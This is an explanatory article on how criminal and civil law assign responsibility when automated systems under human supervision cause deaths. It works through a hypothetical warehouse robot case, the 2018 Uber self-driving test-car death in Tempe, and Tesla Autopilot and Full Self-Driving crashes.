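# Who bears legal responsibility when an AI system with a human supervisor causes death

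## How the law assigns blame for a death

When an AI system causes a death while a person is supposed to be watching it, legal responsibility can fall on that person, the company that used the system, the company that built it, several of them, or nobody. Few of the relevant rules mention AI. Courts mostly apply older law about homicide, negligence, employers and defective products, and the details differ between countries.

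In a hypothetical case, a warehouse company runs twelve robots that carry loaded shelves across its floor. One employee, the monitor, watches them from an office in another city, with a screen and a stop button for each robot. A worker crouches in an aisle to pick up a dropped parcel, and the software of an approaching robot fails to recognise the worker as a person. An amber warning shows on screen nine for four seconds while the monitor is looking at screen two. The robot drives on and kills the worker.

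The possible defendants include the monitor, the human supervisor assigned to watch an automated system and intervene when it fails, and the monitor's manager, who gave one employee twelve screens. They also include the deployer, which is the warehouse company that put the robots to use, and the developer, which is the company that designed and built them. An individual engineer at the developer might also face a charge, say for making the person detector less sensitive because the robots kept stopping for no reason. Real supply chains can be longer. *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper from the Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, adds the firms that collect training data, adapt a general model to a particular job, or write the surrounding software.

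The robot cannot be a defendant, although in the everyday sense it killed the worker. Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, distinguish between causing an event, having duties, being liable to legal sanction and being morally to blame. On their account a robot can be a cause and can have tasks, but it has no duties and nobody can hold it liable, because no legal system treats AI systems, unlike companies, as legal persons. Legislatures could change this, and the Law Commission points out that temples in India and a river in New Zealand already have a form of legal personality. It also warns that developers might use a legally separate AI to avoid liability themselves, and that the AI would need assets of its own before suing it achieved anything. Sachoulidou (2024), in *AI Systems and Criminal Liability*, raises a deeper objection for criminal law, arguing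 that blame and punishment presuppose a capacity for judgement and free will that present systems lack.

### Punishment and compensation

Two kinds of proceeding can follow the death. In a criminal case, the state prosecutes and must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. A conviction can send the monitor or the engineer to prison, while a company can face only fines and other financial or regulatory penalties. The jury decides separately whether each defendant is guilty and cannot divide guilt among them by percentage.

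In a civil case, the worker's family sues for money. The family must prove its claim on the balance of probabilities, meaning that it is more likely true than not, and the court can divide the damages among several parties. One death can lead to both civil and criminal cases with different results, because evidence that a manager was probably careless may be enough to win the lawsuit but far too weak for a conviction.

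### What a homicide charge needs

A prosecutor has to prove conduct, causation and fault. The conduct can be an act, such as the engineer's change to the detector, or a failure to perform a legal duty. A passer-by who sees the robot coming and does nothing usually commits no crime. The monitor is in a different position because they took a job that consists of pressing the button, and a job can create a legal duty. In 1902 an English court convicted a railway gatekeeper of manslaughter because he went to lunch and left the level-crossing gate open, and a train then hit a cart.

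Sachoulidou accepts that a supervisor with a legal duty to monitor and interrupt an AI system can be criminally negligent, but only if the supervisor has "actual meaningful control over subsequent events". She notes that passive monitoring or lack of time can remove that control. A supervisor who gets four seconds of amber light on one of twelve screens barely has such control, if at all.

Mens rea, the mental element of a crime, comes in degrees, and the degree largely determines which charge is available. The most serious degree is intention. Someone who deliberately steers a robot into a worker in order to kill them commits murder, using the robot as a weapon.

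The next mental state is knowledge. For example, a manager sees on camera that a worker is trapped in the robots' path and restarts them anyway to clear a backlog. The manager may not want the worker to die but knows that death is practically certain. The Model Penal Code, a template many US states have drawn on for their criminal statutes, treats such a killing as murder, and an English jury may infer intention from the same facts.

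Recklessness means consciously taking a serious and unjustified risk. Suppose the manager has received three reports of robots failing to stop for crouching workers and keeps the robots running until the holiday rush is over. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?*, a guide for legal practitioners, compares two American prosecutions that bear on such a case. In California, Marjorie Knoller's two large dogs killed a neighbour after she had been warned repeatedly and the dogs had been out of control or threatened people and other dogs about 30 times. A jury convicted Knoller of second-degree murder, and the state's Supreme Court later held in her case that awareness of endangering another person's life is enough for the mental element of that crime. In Indiana, prosecutors charged Ford with reckless homicide after a fuel-tank fire in a Pinto killed three people. They argued that executives had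 known of the design flaw and left it unfixed to save money, but the jury acquitted the company. Just Security concludes that liability may depend on how predictable the specific harm was and how the defendant responded to warnings. Ford's acquittal is weaker support for that conclusion than Knoller's case, because juries do not give reasons for their verdicts.

Specific warnings matter because every engineer knows that a detector will eventually miss somebody. If that knowledge were enough for recklessness, selling almost any machine would be reckless. Sachoulidou describes the same difficulty with intentional offences, for which an abstract awareness that the system might do damage may not be enough. The case for recklessness would be much stronger against an engineer who had read a test report on crouching workers before turning the sensitivity down.

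Criminal negligence requires no awareness of the risk at all. Imagine that the monitor was watching a football match on a phone and never thought about the robots. In England the charge would be gross negligence manslaughter, which, according to the Crown Prosecution Service's *Gross Negligence Manslaughter*, covers a death resulting from a grossly negligent but otherwise lawful act or omission. The leading case, *R v Adomako* (1994), happens to involve a person watching a machine. An anaesthetist failed for about nine minutes to notice that a patient's breathing tube had come off the ventilator. Adams (2021), in *Aspects of Gross Negligence Manslaughter*, takes the modern test from *R v Broughton* (2020), which has six elements:

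- The defendant owed the victim a duty of care.
- The defendant negligently breached it.
- At that moment there was a serious and obvious risk of death.
- A reasonable person would have foreseen that risk.
- The breach caused the death or contributed to it more than minimally.
- The breach was bad enough to deserve criminal punishment.

The standard is objective, so it is no defence that the monitor never thought of the danger. But a lapse of attention is not automatically gross negligence. According to legal notes in the papers of the Gosport Independent Panel, which investigated deaths at an English hospital, inattention can qualify when it goes "beyond mere inadvertence" and concerns an obvious and important matter that the defendant had a duty to address. Watching the football match probably qualifies, but looking at screen two while screen nine lights up probably does not, and may not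 even be ordinary negligence, which is a matter for the civil courts.

Most continental European systems use two levels instead of these four: intent and negligence. They treat conscious risk-taking as intent if the defendant accepted the possible result, and as negligence otherwise.

### When a later mistake breaks the chain

To establish causation, courts first apply the "but for" test, under which a defendant's conduct is a cause of the death if the worker would have lived without it. Here the worker would have lived if the engineer had left the detector alone, if the manager had hired a second monitor, or if the monitor had pressed the button, so all three are causes. Courts then narrow the list by asking whether the death was a reasonably foreseeable result of the defendant's conduct, and whether some intervening event makes it unfair to hold the defendant responsible.

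A free and deliberate choice by somebody else usually breaks the chain of causation. In *R v Kennedy* (2007) the House of Lords held that a drug supplier had not caused the death of an adult who chose to inject the drug. Similarly, if a colleague with a grudge took manual control and drove the robot into the worker, the engineer's change to the detector would not count as a legal cause of the death. English courts rarely let a later mistake excuse the person who made it possible, unless the mistake was extraordinary and largely independent of what came before. In *R v Cheshire* (1991) a gunman's murder conviction stood even though the victim died weeks later of complications from hospital treatment, because the shooting was still a significant cause.

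So the developer could not easily defend itself by pointing to the monitor's four-second lapse, because anyone would expect such lapses from a person with twelve screens. The football match gives the developer a better argument, though it might still fail. The same issue arises outside the warehouse, since a company that stations a person to catch a machine's errors will nearly always have a later human error to point to.

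The Law Commission says defendants might also argue that the AI's unexpected output was the intervening cause. Proving what happened inside the system may be difficult as well. Sachoulidou describes a "problem of many hands", in which so many people and departments have shaped a product that nobody can isolate the critical mistake. She thinks the unpredictability of AI makes this problem worse than in other corporate cases.

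### Three ways to make a company guilty

A company has no mind in which to find intention or recklessness, so the law has to borrow one or do without.

Under the US federal doctrine of respondeat superior, a company is liable for crimes that any employee, whatever their rank, commits in their work and at least partly for its benefit. The Supreme Court approved the rule in 1909 in a case about illegal railway rebates. The rule easily covers a monitor who criminally ignores warnings in order to keep shipments moving, but is harder to apply to one who ignores them to watch football. Homicide, however, is mostly a matter of state law. The Model Penal Code is narrower for most serious crimes and requires that the board or a senior manager authorised or recklessly tolerated the offence. In English law, a company is liable for junior employees' offences mainly when the offence requires no guilty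 mind (mens rea).

For other crimes, English courts have traditionally used the identification doctrine, under which a company has a guilty mind only if someone senior enough to count as its "directing mind and will" has one. The Crown Prosecution Service's *Corporate Prosecutions* traces the rule to *Tesco v Nattrass* (1972), in which the House of Lords refused to treat a supermarket manager as the company. In a 2018 case against Barclays, the High Court held that even a director qualifies only with full discretion to act independently of the board in the relevant matter. Neither the monitor nor the monitor's manager would meet this test. Parliament has now loosened the rule through section 250 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026, in force since 29 June, under which a company can be guilty of any offence that a senior manager commits within the scope of the manager's authority. Hargreaves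 (2026) notes in *Section 250* that good compliance procedures are no defence. It is unclear whether the section applies to a workplace death. The law firm Travers Smith suggests that prosecutors could now attribute a senior manager's gross negligence manslaughter to the company, but Parliament abolished that offence for companies in 2007, and a court would have to reconcile the two statutes.

The remaining method defines the crime by the organisation's own failings and does not require a guilty individual. The UK offence of corporate manslaughter is an example. Prosecutors must prove a gross breach of the duty of care but need not show that a "controlling mind" was personally responsible, according to the Crown Prosecution Service's *Corporate Manslaughter*. In the warehouse case, the evidence would cover staffing, training, earlier near misses and who approved the twelve screens. This method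 differs from collective knowledge, a disputed doctrine that attributes to a company the combined knowledge of its employees.

### Suing for the death

Most civil claims would start with negligence. The family must show that a defendant owed the worker a duty of care, fell below the standard of a reasonable person in that position, and so caused a foreseeable kind of harm. Nobody need have foreseen the exact accident. The Law Commission gives the example of a thoroughly tested household robot that injures an infant for reasons nobody can discover. Harm of that general kind is foreseeable when a robot shares a room with a child, even if it is very unlikely. But if the makers took every reasonable precaution, they breached no duty and the claim fails.

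The deployer is also liable in civil law for its employees' negligence at work. Shoosmiths' *New tech old law part 2* explains that an organisation generally cannot be vicariously liable for an AI tool in the same way, because the tool has no legal personality and so no liability to pass on. The family therefore has to show that someone was negligent or that the company breached a duty of its own. In most US states, the family would face another obstacle, because workers' compensation schemes pay out regardless of fault and in exchange bar ordinary negligence suits against the employer. The family would probably sue the developer instead.

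The natural claim there is product liability, which makes a maker liable in civil law for harm done by a defective product. The defect might be a fault in one unit, such as a loose sensor. It might be in the design, if every robot of that model misses crouching people and a safer alternative was practical. Or it might be a missing warning, for instance that one person cannot safely supervise twelve robots. In England the maker's liability for a death is strict, so the family need not prove carelessness. Enyo Law's *Liability in the Age of AI* (2026) reports that this regime covers AI built into a physical product such as a robot. The family must still prove the defect and that it caused the death. The Law Commission observes that this can require expensive experts, and that the developer may resist handing over technical details by claiming they are trade secrets.

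When several parties are at fault, juries in the United States commonly assign each a percentage of the responsibility, an approach called comparative fault. Suppose the worker came from an outside contractor, so the family can sue both companies. The jury values the loss at $10 million and puts 50 percent of the fault on the developer, 35 percent on the deployer and 15 percent on the worker, who had entered an aisle marked for robots only. The family's award falls to $8.5 million. The developer's share is $5 million and the deployer's is $3.5 million. States differ on whether the family can collect the whole sum from one defendant if the other cannot pay, and many refuse any award to a claimant who was mostly to blame. English courts also reduce damages for a victim's own carelessness.

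### The responsibility gap

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn from experience create a "responsibility gap". In one of his examples, a robot pet teaches itself to gallop to save battery power and runs into a child. Matthias reasoned that neither the maker nor the owner could have predicted this, so blaming either would be unjust. The same gap could arise in a warehouse if the developer had tested the detector on thousands of crouching figures, the deployer had staffed the control room properly, and the monitor was alert, but the robot still failed for reasons nobody could reconstruct.

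Lawyers disagree about how worrying this is. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group that publishes non-binding statements on how English law applies to new technology, concluded in July 2026 that existing private law can largely handle harm from AI, according to SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026). That conclusion concerns compensation, not criminal law. Sachoulidou would rather accept a gap in criminal liability than convict the nearest human on a simplified theory of causation. The Law Commission treats gaps as possible but unproven, and adds that plenty of harm that doesn't involve AI already leads to no liability.

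The original warehouse case is not a gap in Matthias's sense, because someone chose twelve screens and someone turned down the detector. The difficulty is whether any one person did enough wrong to be guilty of a crime. When real automated systems under human supervision have killed people, was nobody at fault, or did the law fail to hold the people at fault responsible?

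## The Uber test car death: operator convicted, company not charged

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. She was the first pedestrian known to have died in a collision with a self-driving car. Rafaela Vasquez, the human supervisor, was in the driver's seat with a television show streaming on her phone. She later pleaded guilty to a crime. Uber had developed the driving software and put the car on the road, but it never faced a criminal charge over the death.

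The fullest account of the crash is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). The NTSB is a US federal agency that investigates transport accidents but does not decide who is legally at fault.

### The last six seconds

The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber had fitted with its own sensors and software. It had been driving itself for 19 minutes and was travelling at about 44 mph in the right-hand lane. Herzberg was crossing from the left, away from any crosswalk.

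| Seconds before impact | Uber's software | Vasquez |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | | Looks down towards the bottom of the centre console |
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg; the software classifies her as a vehicle outside the car's path | Looking down |
| 5.2 | Reclassifies her as an unknown, stationary object | Looking down |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Switches several times between "vehicle" and "unknown object" | Looking down |
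| 2.6 | Reclassifies her as a bicycle, still outside the car's path | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Reclassifies her as an unknown object partly in the car's lane; plans to steer around her | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Reclassifies her as a bicycle directly ahead; registers an emergency and holds off braking for one second | Looks up at about this time |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
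| 0.02 | Hands over control | Turns the steering wheel |
| Impact | Car hits Herzberg at 39 mph | Brakes 0.7 seconds later |

The software tracked Herzberg for more than five seconds without ever classifying her as a pedestrian. Each time it changed her classification, it discarded the record of where she had been and treated her as a new object that was standing still or, after a further reading, as traffic moving along the next lane. Uber's engineers had not programmed it to account for people crossing the road away from a crosswalk.

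Uber deliberately built in the one-second pause, which it called "action suppression", for any emergency that needed hard braking, because false alarms could otherwise make the car brake violently. The pause gave the software time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over, but the operator got no alert when it began. After the pause, the car would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision entirely. Braking within Uber's limits could no longer prevent it, so the software did not brake hard just to reduce the force of the impact. The car had already slowed slightly because it was preparing for a right turn.

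Volvo had built the car with a separate emergency braking system that could detect pedestrians. Uber's installation switched this system off whenever Uber's software was driving, because the two sets of radar used the same frequencies and the brakes could not rank competing commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. Its system avoided the collision in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to under 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, and Volvo had an interest in the result. But Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, recreated the crash on a closed course with a moving dummy, and a standard XC90 also either stopped in time or slowed significantly.

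A camera inside the car recorded Vasquez's gaze. While the car was moving, she spent 34 percent of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, and she looked there 23 times in the last three minutes before the crash. Her longest look away lasted 26.5 seconds and came on the same stretch of road during the previous lap. According to the streaming provider's records, the television show played on her account from 9:16 p.m. until 9:59 p.m., a minute after the crash. The phone was outside the camera's view, so the evidence that she was watching the show is circumstantial. Vasquez told investigators that her own phone had been in her bag and that she had been attending to the tablet on which operators logged events, but the tablet's data showed no interaction at the time.

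The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start braking in time to prevent the crash. That estimate may be too high for someone supervising a self-driving car, because Uber expected operators to intervene only when a collision was imminent, and even an alert operator might have waited to see whether the car would brake by itself. Visual Expert, a website on human factors, argues that the agency's conclusion about Vasquez contradicts its own discussion of how badly people supervise automation. This objection weakens the claim that an attentive operator would have prevented the collision, but it does less to weaken the claim that such an operator would have braked before impact, which might have saved Herzberg's life.

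### Uber's decisions before the crash

Uber originally put two people in each test car, one to watch the road and one in the passenger seat to log unusual events. In September and October 2017 it switched to a single operator. It said that a new tablet had made logging easier and that the change allowed it to run more cars. But the second person had also helped watch the road and served as a reminder to the driver to pay attention.

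The main remaining check on operators was the camera inside the car. Supervisors rarely looked at the recordings, and usually only after someone had reported a possible violation. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber still caught 18 operators breaking its ban on phones. Operators could be dismissed for using a phone at the wheel, but Uber dismissed only nine of the 18 and retrained the others. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's recordings before the crash. She had completed the route 73 times, had no disciplinary record and had received a reward for her performance in the last quarter of 2017.

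Uber's self-driving division employed more than 1,000 people but had no safety department, no formal safety plan and no dedicated safety manager. The head of operations also served as safety manager despite having no experience in safety management.

The NTSB nevertheless put Vasquez first, giving the probable cause of the crash as "the failure of the vehicle operator to monitor the driving environment". It listed Uber's failings as contributing factors: poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators, and too little protection against automation complacency, the tendency to stop checking a system that rarely fails. It attributed all of these to Uber's "inadequate safety culture". The last factors it listed were Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by methamphetamine and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

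The ranking has no legal force, and federal law keeps such reports out of civil damages suits. The ranking is also hard to reconcile with another of the agency's findings, that Vasquez's prolonged distraction was "a typical effect of automation complacency". If the job typically has this effect on people, the company that designed it should arguably rank higher. Bruce Landsberg, the agency's vice chairman, wrote in a concurring statement that the crash was predictable and avoidable, and criticised both Vasquez and Uber's management.

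### The case against Vasquez

Uber settled with Herzberg's family, so no jury divided the fault among the company, Vasquez and Herzberg. Fortune (2019) reports that Uber also closed its Arizona testing programme soon after the crash.

The criminal case took much longer. Prosecutors in Maricopa County, which includes Tempe, had worked with Uber before, so they passed the file to Yavapai County to avoid a conflict of interest. In a one-page letter dated 4 March 2019, the Yavapai County Attorney, Sheila Polk, found "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation" (Polk, 2019). She thought the video of the collision was probably misleading and recommended an expert analysis of what the person in the driver's seat "would or should have seen that night". She sent the case back to Maricopa County because clearing Uber had removed the conflict.

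As a result, the only office without a conflict of interest decided not to prosecute Uber before anyone had decided whether to charge Vasquez. That decision was not an acquittal, so Maricopa County could in principle have reconsidered charging Uber. But doing so would have revived the conflict that had led it to hand off the case.

In August 2020 a Maricopa County grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide. In Arizona, a person commits this crime by causing a death through failure to perceive a substantial and unjustifiable risk, when that failure grossly deviates from the care a reasonable person would take. The allegation resembles the hypothetical warehouse monitor who watches a football match on a phone, except that Vasquez had only one machine to watch and was sitting inside it.

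Vasquez pleaded not guilty. Her lawyers said she had been listening to the show, not watching it, and had been looking at messages from colleagues on a work phone. This account differed from what she had told federal investigators, but if true, it meant part of the distraction came from her job. Her lawyers also argued that Uber shared the blame because it had sent her out without a second operator and a crash was bound to happen eventually.

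Uber's negligence would not have been a defence, since two parties can both be guilty of causing the same death. But it might have helped Vasquez argue that her lapse was not a gross deviation from reasonable care, because most people would eventually lose concentration in her position. Against this, the prosecution could point out that a show had been streaming since before the car left the garage, which makes her inattention look more like a decision than a lapse.

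Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023, so no jury heard these arguments. The judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Endangerment means recklessly exposing another person to a substantial risk of imminent death or physical injury. Recklessness requires awareness of the risk, which negligent homicide does not, so in that respect she admitted to something more serious. But endangerment does not require proof that the defendant caused a death, so her conviction does not settle whose conduct legally caused Herzberg's death.

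### Whether Arizona could have convicted Uber

Polk did not cite the statute that governs the criminal liability of companies in Arizona, section 13-305 of the state's code. According to the Arizona Legislature's *Criminal liability of enterprises; definitions*, a company commits an offence in any of these situations:

- The offence consists of failing to perform a specific duty imposed by law.
- The directors or a "high managerial agent" engaged in the conduct on the company's behalf, or authorised, solicited, commanded or "recklessly tolerated" it.
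- Any employee engaged in the conduct while working on the company's behalf, provided that the offence is minor or that the statute defining it makes companies liable.

Under the federal rule of respondeat superior, a crime Vasquez committed as part of her job could have been enough to convict Uber if she acted partly for its benefit. Arizona law required more, because negligent homicide is a felony and its definition has no special provision for companies. Prosecutors would have had to prove that a director or high managerial agent (an officer or someone with similar authority over company policy) was at fault.

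An earlier Arizona case shows how prosecutors might have charged Uber. In 2001 James Gamble, a sewer worker in Yuma, climbed into an underground tank, passed out from toxic gas and drowned. A contractor's employee died trying to rescue him. In *State v. Far West Water & Sewer Inc* (2010), the Arizona Court of Appeals upheld the company's conviction for negligent homicide, along with $1.77 million in fines and penalties for all its offences. The court rejected the company's argument that only a human being can commit such a crime. It also found enough evidence that two people were high managerial agents: the president, Brent Weidman, and Rex Noll, who supervised the sewage division and helped to set its policy on entering tanks. The crew's foreperson did not qualify.

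By that standard, Vasquez's immediate supervisor probably would not have counted, but the head of Uber's self-driving division and its head of operations probably would. A prosecutor could have argued that these executives were themselves criminally negligent when they removed the second operator, failed to monitor the remaining one, and allowed the car to run without Volvo's emergency braking or an equivalent. Reckless tolerance would have been harder to prove, because it would have required showing that an executive knew operators were using their phones and let them continue.

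Some of the evidence would have been in Uber's files. The disciplinary records of the 18 operators could have supported a case of reckless tolerance, if someone senior saw them and approved keeping nine of those operators. Documents about the switch to one operator might have shown whether anyone had warned against it. Uber's training materials would have helped prove that the hazard was foreseeable, because trainees practised on a closed course with motorised dummies that imitated jaywalking pedestrians.

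Uber executives had also received a written warning. Five days before the crash, Robbie Miller, a manager in the company's self-driving programme, emailed them that the cars were routinely having accidents, usually because of poor operators or the technology. The email became public in December 2018, three months before Polk wrote her letter. It would not have settled the matter, because Uber could have answered that other drivers were at fault in most of the accidents. The NTSB counted 37 earlier crashes and incidents in self-driving mode, and in 33 of them another vehicle had hit the test car.

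Uber would have had better defences than Far West, the sewer company. Far West had given its workers almost no safety training and had ignored detailed federal rules on entering confined spaces, though a consultant had told Weidman and Noll about those rules six months before the deaths. Uber had trained Vasquez for three weeks and banned phones. Switching off Volvo's braking broke no federal vehicle standard, and Arizona imposed hardly any requirements on companies that tested with a person in the car. A prosecutor could have pointed instead to 2015 guidelines on training and overseeing test drivers from the engineering body SAE International, as the judge in the Far West trial had allowed jurors to consider industry practice.

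Uber could also have argued that Vasquez's conduct broke the chain of causation. Far West made this argument about its foreperson, who had turned on the pumps that sent sewage into the tank. The court rejected it because a mistake by someone with so little training was entirely foreseeable. Uber's argument would have been stronger because Vasquez had been told the rule and broke it. But after 18 similar violations, it would have been hard to call another one extraordinary.

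The remaining possibility was that Uber had failed to perform a specific legal duty. In the Far West case, the trial court relied on an employer's long-established duty to provide a safe workplace. Herzberg did not work for Uber, and it is unclear whether a general duty to take care around other road users would be specific enough.

A conviction was therefore far from certain, but "no basis" is a much stronger conclusion than "not enough evidence", and Polk gave no reasons for it. It is unclear from her letter whether her office applied section 13-305, which executives it considered, or whether it obtained Uber's internal records. It is also unclear whether the obstacle was the law, causation or a lack of proof about what managers knew. She made the decision eight months before the NTSB adopted its final report, which included findings on how Uber supervised its operators.

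### Charging a programmer

The Arizona Revised Statutes' *Criminal liability of an individual for conduct of an enterprise* (2023) makes people who commit an offence on a company's behalf as liable as if they had acted for themselves. For example, a jury convicted Weidman, the sewer company's president, of two counts of negligent homicide, and the Arizona Court of Appeals affirmed the convictions in *State v. Weidman*. He could have gone to prison for up to three years and nine months. According to EHS Today's *Arizona*, the judge instead gave him seven years' probation and 840 hours of community service teaching safety classes.

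Weidman, however, ran the company and knew that his crews were entering the tanks. A programmer at Uber, such as the engineer who wrote the one-second delay, would have been much harder to convict. Without the delay, the car could have started braking 1.2 seconds before impact, but the software still could not have slowed the car at more than 7 metres per second squared, and it had to build up to that rate gradually. A rough calculation suggests that the car would still have hit Herzberg at 30 to 35 mph, compared with the actual 39 mph. It would be difficult to prove beyond reasonable doubt that she would have survived.

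Changing several parts of the software together would have made a much bigger difference. Uber simulated the crash with a version from September 2018, which could anticipate people crossing away from crosswalks. In the simulation, the car began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided the collision. But a team of engineers presumably made these changes, as a team had made the earlier design, so a prosecutor would have faced Sachoulidou's "problem of many hands".

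The programmer's state of mind would have been another obstacle. Everyone involved expected a test system to make errors, and Uber relied on an attentive operator to deal with them. An engineer could reasonably assume that someone else was making sure the operators paid attention. Those who knew that the car would not brake hard may not have known how many operators had been caught with phones, and the operators' supervisors, who may have known about the phones, may not have known about the limit on braking. The NTSB did not describe any engineer who had seen reports of near misses with pedestrians and kept the delay anyway.

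### The moral crumple zone

The researcher Madeleine Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for cases where the nearest human takes the blame for a machine. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) examines several well-known accidents involving automated systems and the media coverage that followed. EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers, explains the metaphor in its description of a session she led. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, while in a moral crumple zone the human operator absorbs the moral and legal responsibility, which protects the technological system. This can be unintentional or deliberate.

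The outcome in Tempe fits this description. Vasquez, the nearest human, received the only criminal punishment, while the company that had designed her job and the car's software received none. The facts fit less well, because the idea is most persuasive when the operator had little real control, and Vasquez had a steering wheel, a brake pedal and a clear view of the road. She was also culpably distracted, so it would be misleading to call her an innocent scapegoat.

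The idea can still apply to a guilty operator if it concerns how blame is divided, not whether the operator deserves any. If Volvo's emergency braking had been on that night, Herzberg would probably have survived even with Vasquez looking at her phone, and Vasquez might have faced nothing worse than dismissal. The death required both her distraction and Uber's decisions. Yet Polk requested further investigation only into what the person in the driver's seat should have seen.

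This broader version can apply to almost anyone convicted after an accident at work. A manager could nearly always have prevented the death, but that alone does not make the manager a criminal. Showing that Vasquez absorbed blame belonging to Uber's executives would first require showing that the executives were criminally negligent, which no prosecutor tried to do.

The difference in treatment may also reflect how much easier it was to build a case against Vasquez, rather than a wish to protect the technology. A camera had recorded where she was looking, and the police could get her viewing records from a streaming company. A case against an executive would have depended on internal emails and colleagues' testimony to show who knew of the 18 phone violations and what they did about them.

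## Tesla crashes: drivers charged, maker sued

Unlike Rafaela Vasquez, whom Uber paid to supervise a prototype, Tesla's customers supervise similar software unpaid, in cars they own. Some have killed people while doing so. Prosecutors in California and Texas charged only the driver in two such crashes. In Florida, the victims of another crash sued Tesla, and a jury found both the driver and the company at fault.

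### Autopilot and Full Self-Driving

In 2019, Tesla's Autopilot combined cruise control that adjusts to the traffic ahead with automatic steering within a lane. It did not stop for red lights or stop signs. Full Self-Driving, a more advanced option, can follow a route through city streets, turning and stopping at junctions. Despite the names, Tesla tells users of both systems to watch the road and be ready to take over at any moment. Engineers call this Level 2 automation, in which the car steers and controls its speed while a human supervises continuously.

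The law treats the person in the driver's seat as the driver. California's vehicle code, for example, defines a driver as someone who drives a vehicle or is in actual physical control of it. A person who can brake or steer at any moment will usually meet that definition, even with their hands off the wheel. Some newer laws protect users of self-driving cars from prosecution, but not people whose cars need constant supervision.

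A Tesla driver is easier to prosecute than the monitor in the hypothetical warehouse because every driver owes a duty of care to other road users, whatever software is running. The monitor's duty depended on the terms of a job.

### Kevin Aziz Riad

On 29 December 2019, Kevin Aziz Riad exited a freeway in Gardena, California, with Autopilot engaged in his Tesla Model S. The car ran a red light at 74 mph and hit a Honda Civic, killing Gilberto Alcazar Lopez and Maria Guadalupe Nieves-Lopez.

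Los Angeles County prosecutors charged him in October 2021 with two counts of vehicular manslaughter. According to Krisher and Dazio (2022), he appeared to be the first person in the United States to face a felony charge over a fatal crash that occurred while a motorist was using a partially automated driving system. Vasquez was indicted earlier, but she was operating a test car. A Tesla engineer testified that nobody had applied the brakes (The Truth About Cars, *Tesla Driver Receives Felony For Fatal Autopilot Collision*).

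Aziz Riad pleaded no contest to both gross-negligence counts, accepting conviction without admitting guilt. He could have gone to prison for more than seven years, but in June 2023 a judge gave him two years' probation, with 90 days of house arrest, 31 days of work service and 100 hours of community service. He also had to pay $23,000 in restitution. Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla driver sentenced to probation for deadly Autopilot crash* reports that he could face four years in state prison if he broke the terms of his probation.

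Alcazar Lopez's widow told reporters she blamed both Aziz Riad and Tesla, according to The Star's *As a criminal case against a Tesla driver wraps up* (2023). The plea meant no jury considered what Autopilot had contributed. Six months after the sentence, Tesla recalled more than 2 million vehicles to fix what Fortune (2023) described as a defective system for making sure drivers pay attention. The recall followed a two-year federal investigation.

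Earlier news of the defect would probably not have cleared Aziz Riad, since a driver who speeds through a red light is at fault even if the car should have done more to keep him alert. But his lawyers could have argued, as Vasquez's did, that the system made inattention likely and that his lapse therefore did not amount to gross negligence.

### Michael Butler and the accelerator

On 19 June 2026 Michael Butler, a 44-year-old DoorDash delivery driver, crashed his Tesla Model 3 into a house in Katy, Texas, a suburb of Houston. The car killed Martha Avila, 76, in the front room. Police arrested Butler for manslaughter on 1 July.

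Reuters' *Tesla driver charged with manslaughter over crash into Texas home* (2026) summarises the arrest affidavit. The car reached 73 mph, more than double the speed limit, and Butler did not touch the brake pedal in the last minute before the crash. He told police that he had been using Full Self-Driving, had changed the music on the touchscreen and had eventually "passed out". He denied feeling ill, and tests found no alcohol or common street drugs.

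Tesla disputed his account within days of the crash. Chief executive Elon Musk wrote that Full Self-Driving drives slowly on residential streets. Ashok Elluswamy, who runs Tesla's AI work, wrote that Butler had overridden the system by pressing the accelerator all the way down and kept it pressed after the impact, as ABC News' *Texas man charged with manslaughter in Tesla crash that killed a woman* (2026) reports.

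Court records support Tesla's account of the override. According to ABC7 Chicago's *Man charged with manslaughter after Tesla crashes into Texas home, killing woman* (2026), investigators concluded from the car's crash data that Butler had rolled through a stop sign while pressing the accelerator. The car was supposed to turn left, but the steering wheel turned right. Within six seconds the pedal was fully down, and the car left the ground before it hit the house. Investigators found no mechanical fault. They also searched Butler's phone with his consent and found Google searches such as "Tesla FSD too timid".

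Manslaughter in Texas requires recklessness, so an override alone doesn't prove it. A man who has passed out can hold down a pedal without being aware of any risk. The searches suggest that impatience with the software could have been a reason to press it deliberately, but impatience doesn't explain why he kept accelerating towards a house without braking or turning away. A blackout would explain that better, although tests for a seizure, a stroke and a heart attack were negative. Prosecutors could also argue that he was reckless earlier, for instance if he had felt himself falling asleep and kept driving.

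For Tesla, the override matters more than whether Butler was conscious. If his foot cancelled the software's control of the car's speed, the company can argue that its software did not cause the crash. A lawyer for Avila's family might answer that a car sold with a driver-monitoring system should respond when the driver passes out.

The evidence about the pedal came from the car. Ryan Zehl, the family's lawyer, told ABC News that Teslas send a "collision snapshot" to the company's servers after a significant crash. This meant Tesla could announce what Butler had done before prosecutors charged him, when he claimed to remember nothing. Tesla also had an interest in blaming him. *Tesla sued over fatal Texas crash the driver says happened on Autopilot* (Stan, 2026) reports that Avila's daughter and son-in-law sued both Tesla and Butler within a week of the crash, seeking more than $1 million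 plus punitive damages.

Investigators downloaded data themselves, so they did not rely entirely on Tesla. But pedal and steering records mainly show what the driver did. Investigators would probably need Tesla's help to find out what the software detected and why it responded as it did. A court that sees only these records will learn much more about the driver's mistakes than about Tesla's.

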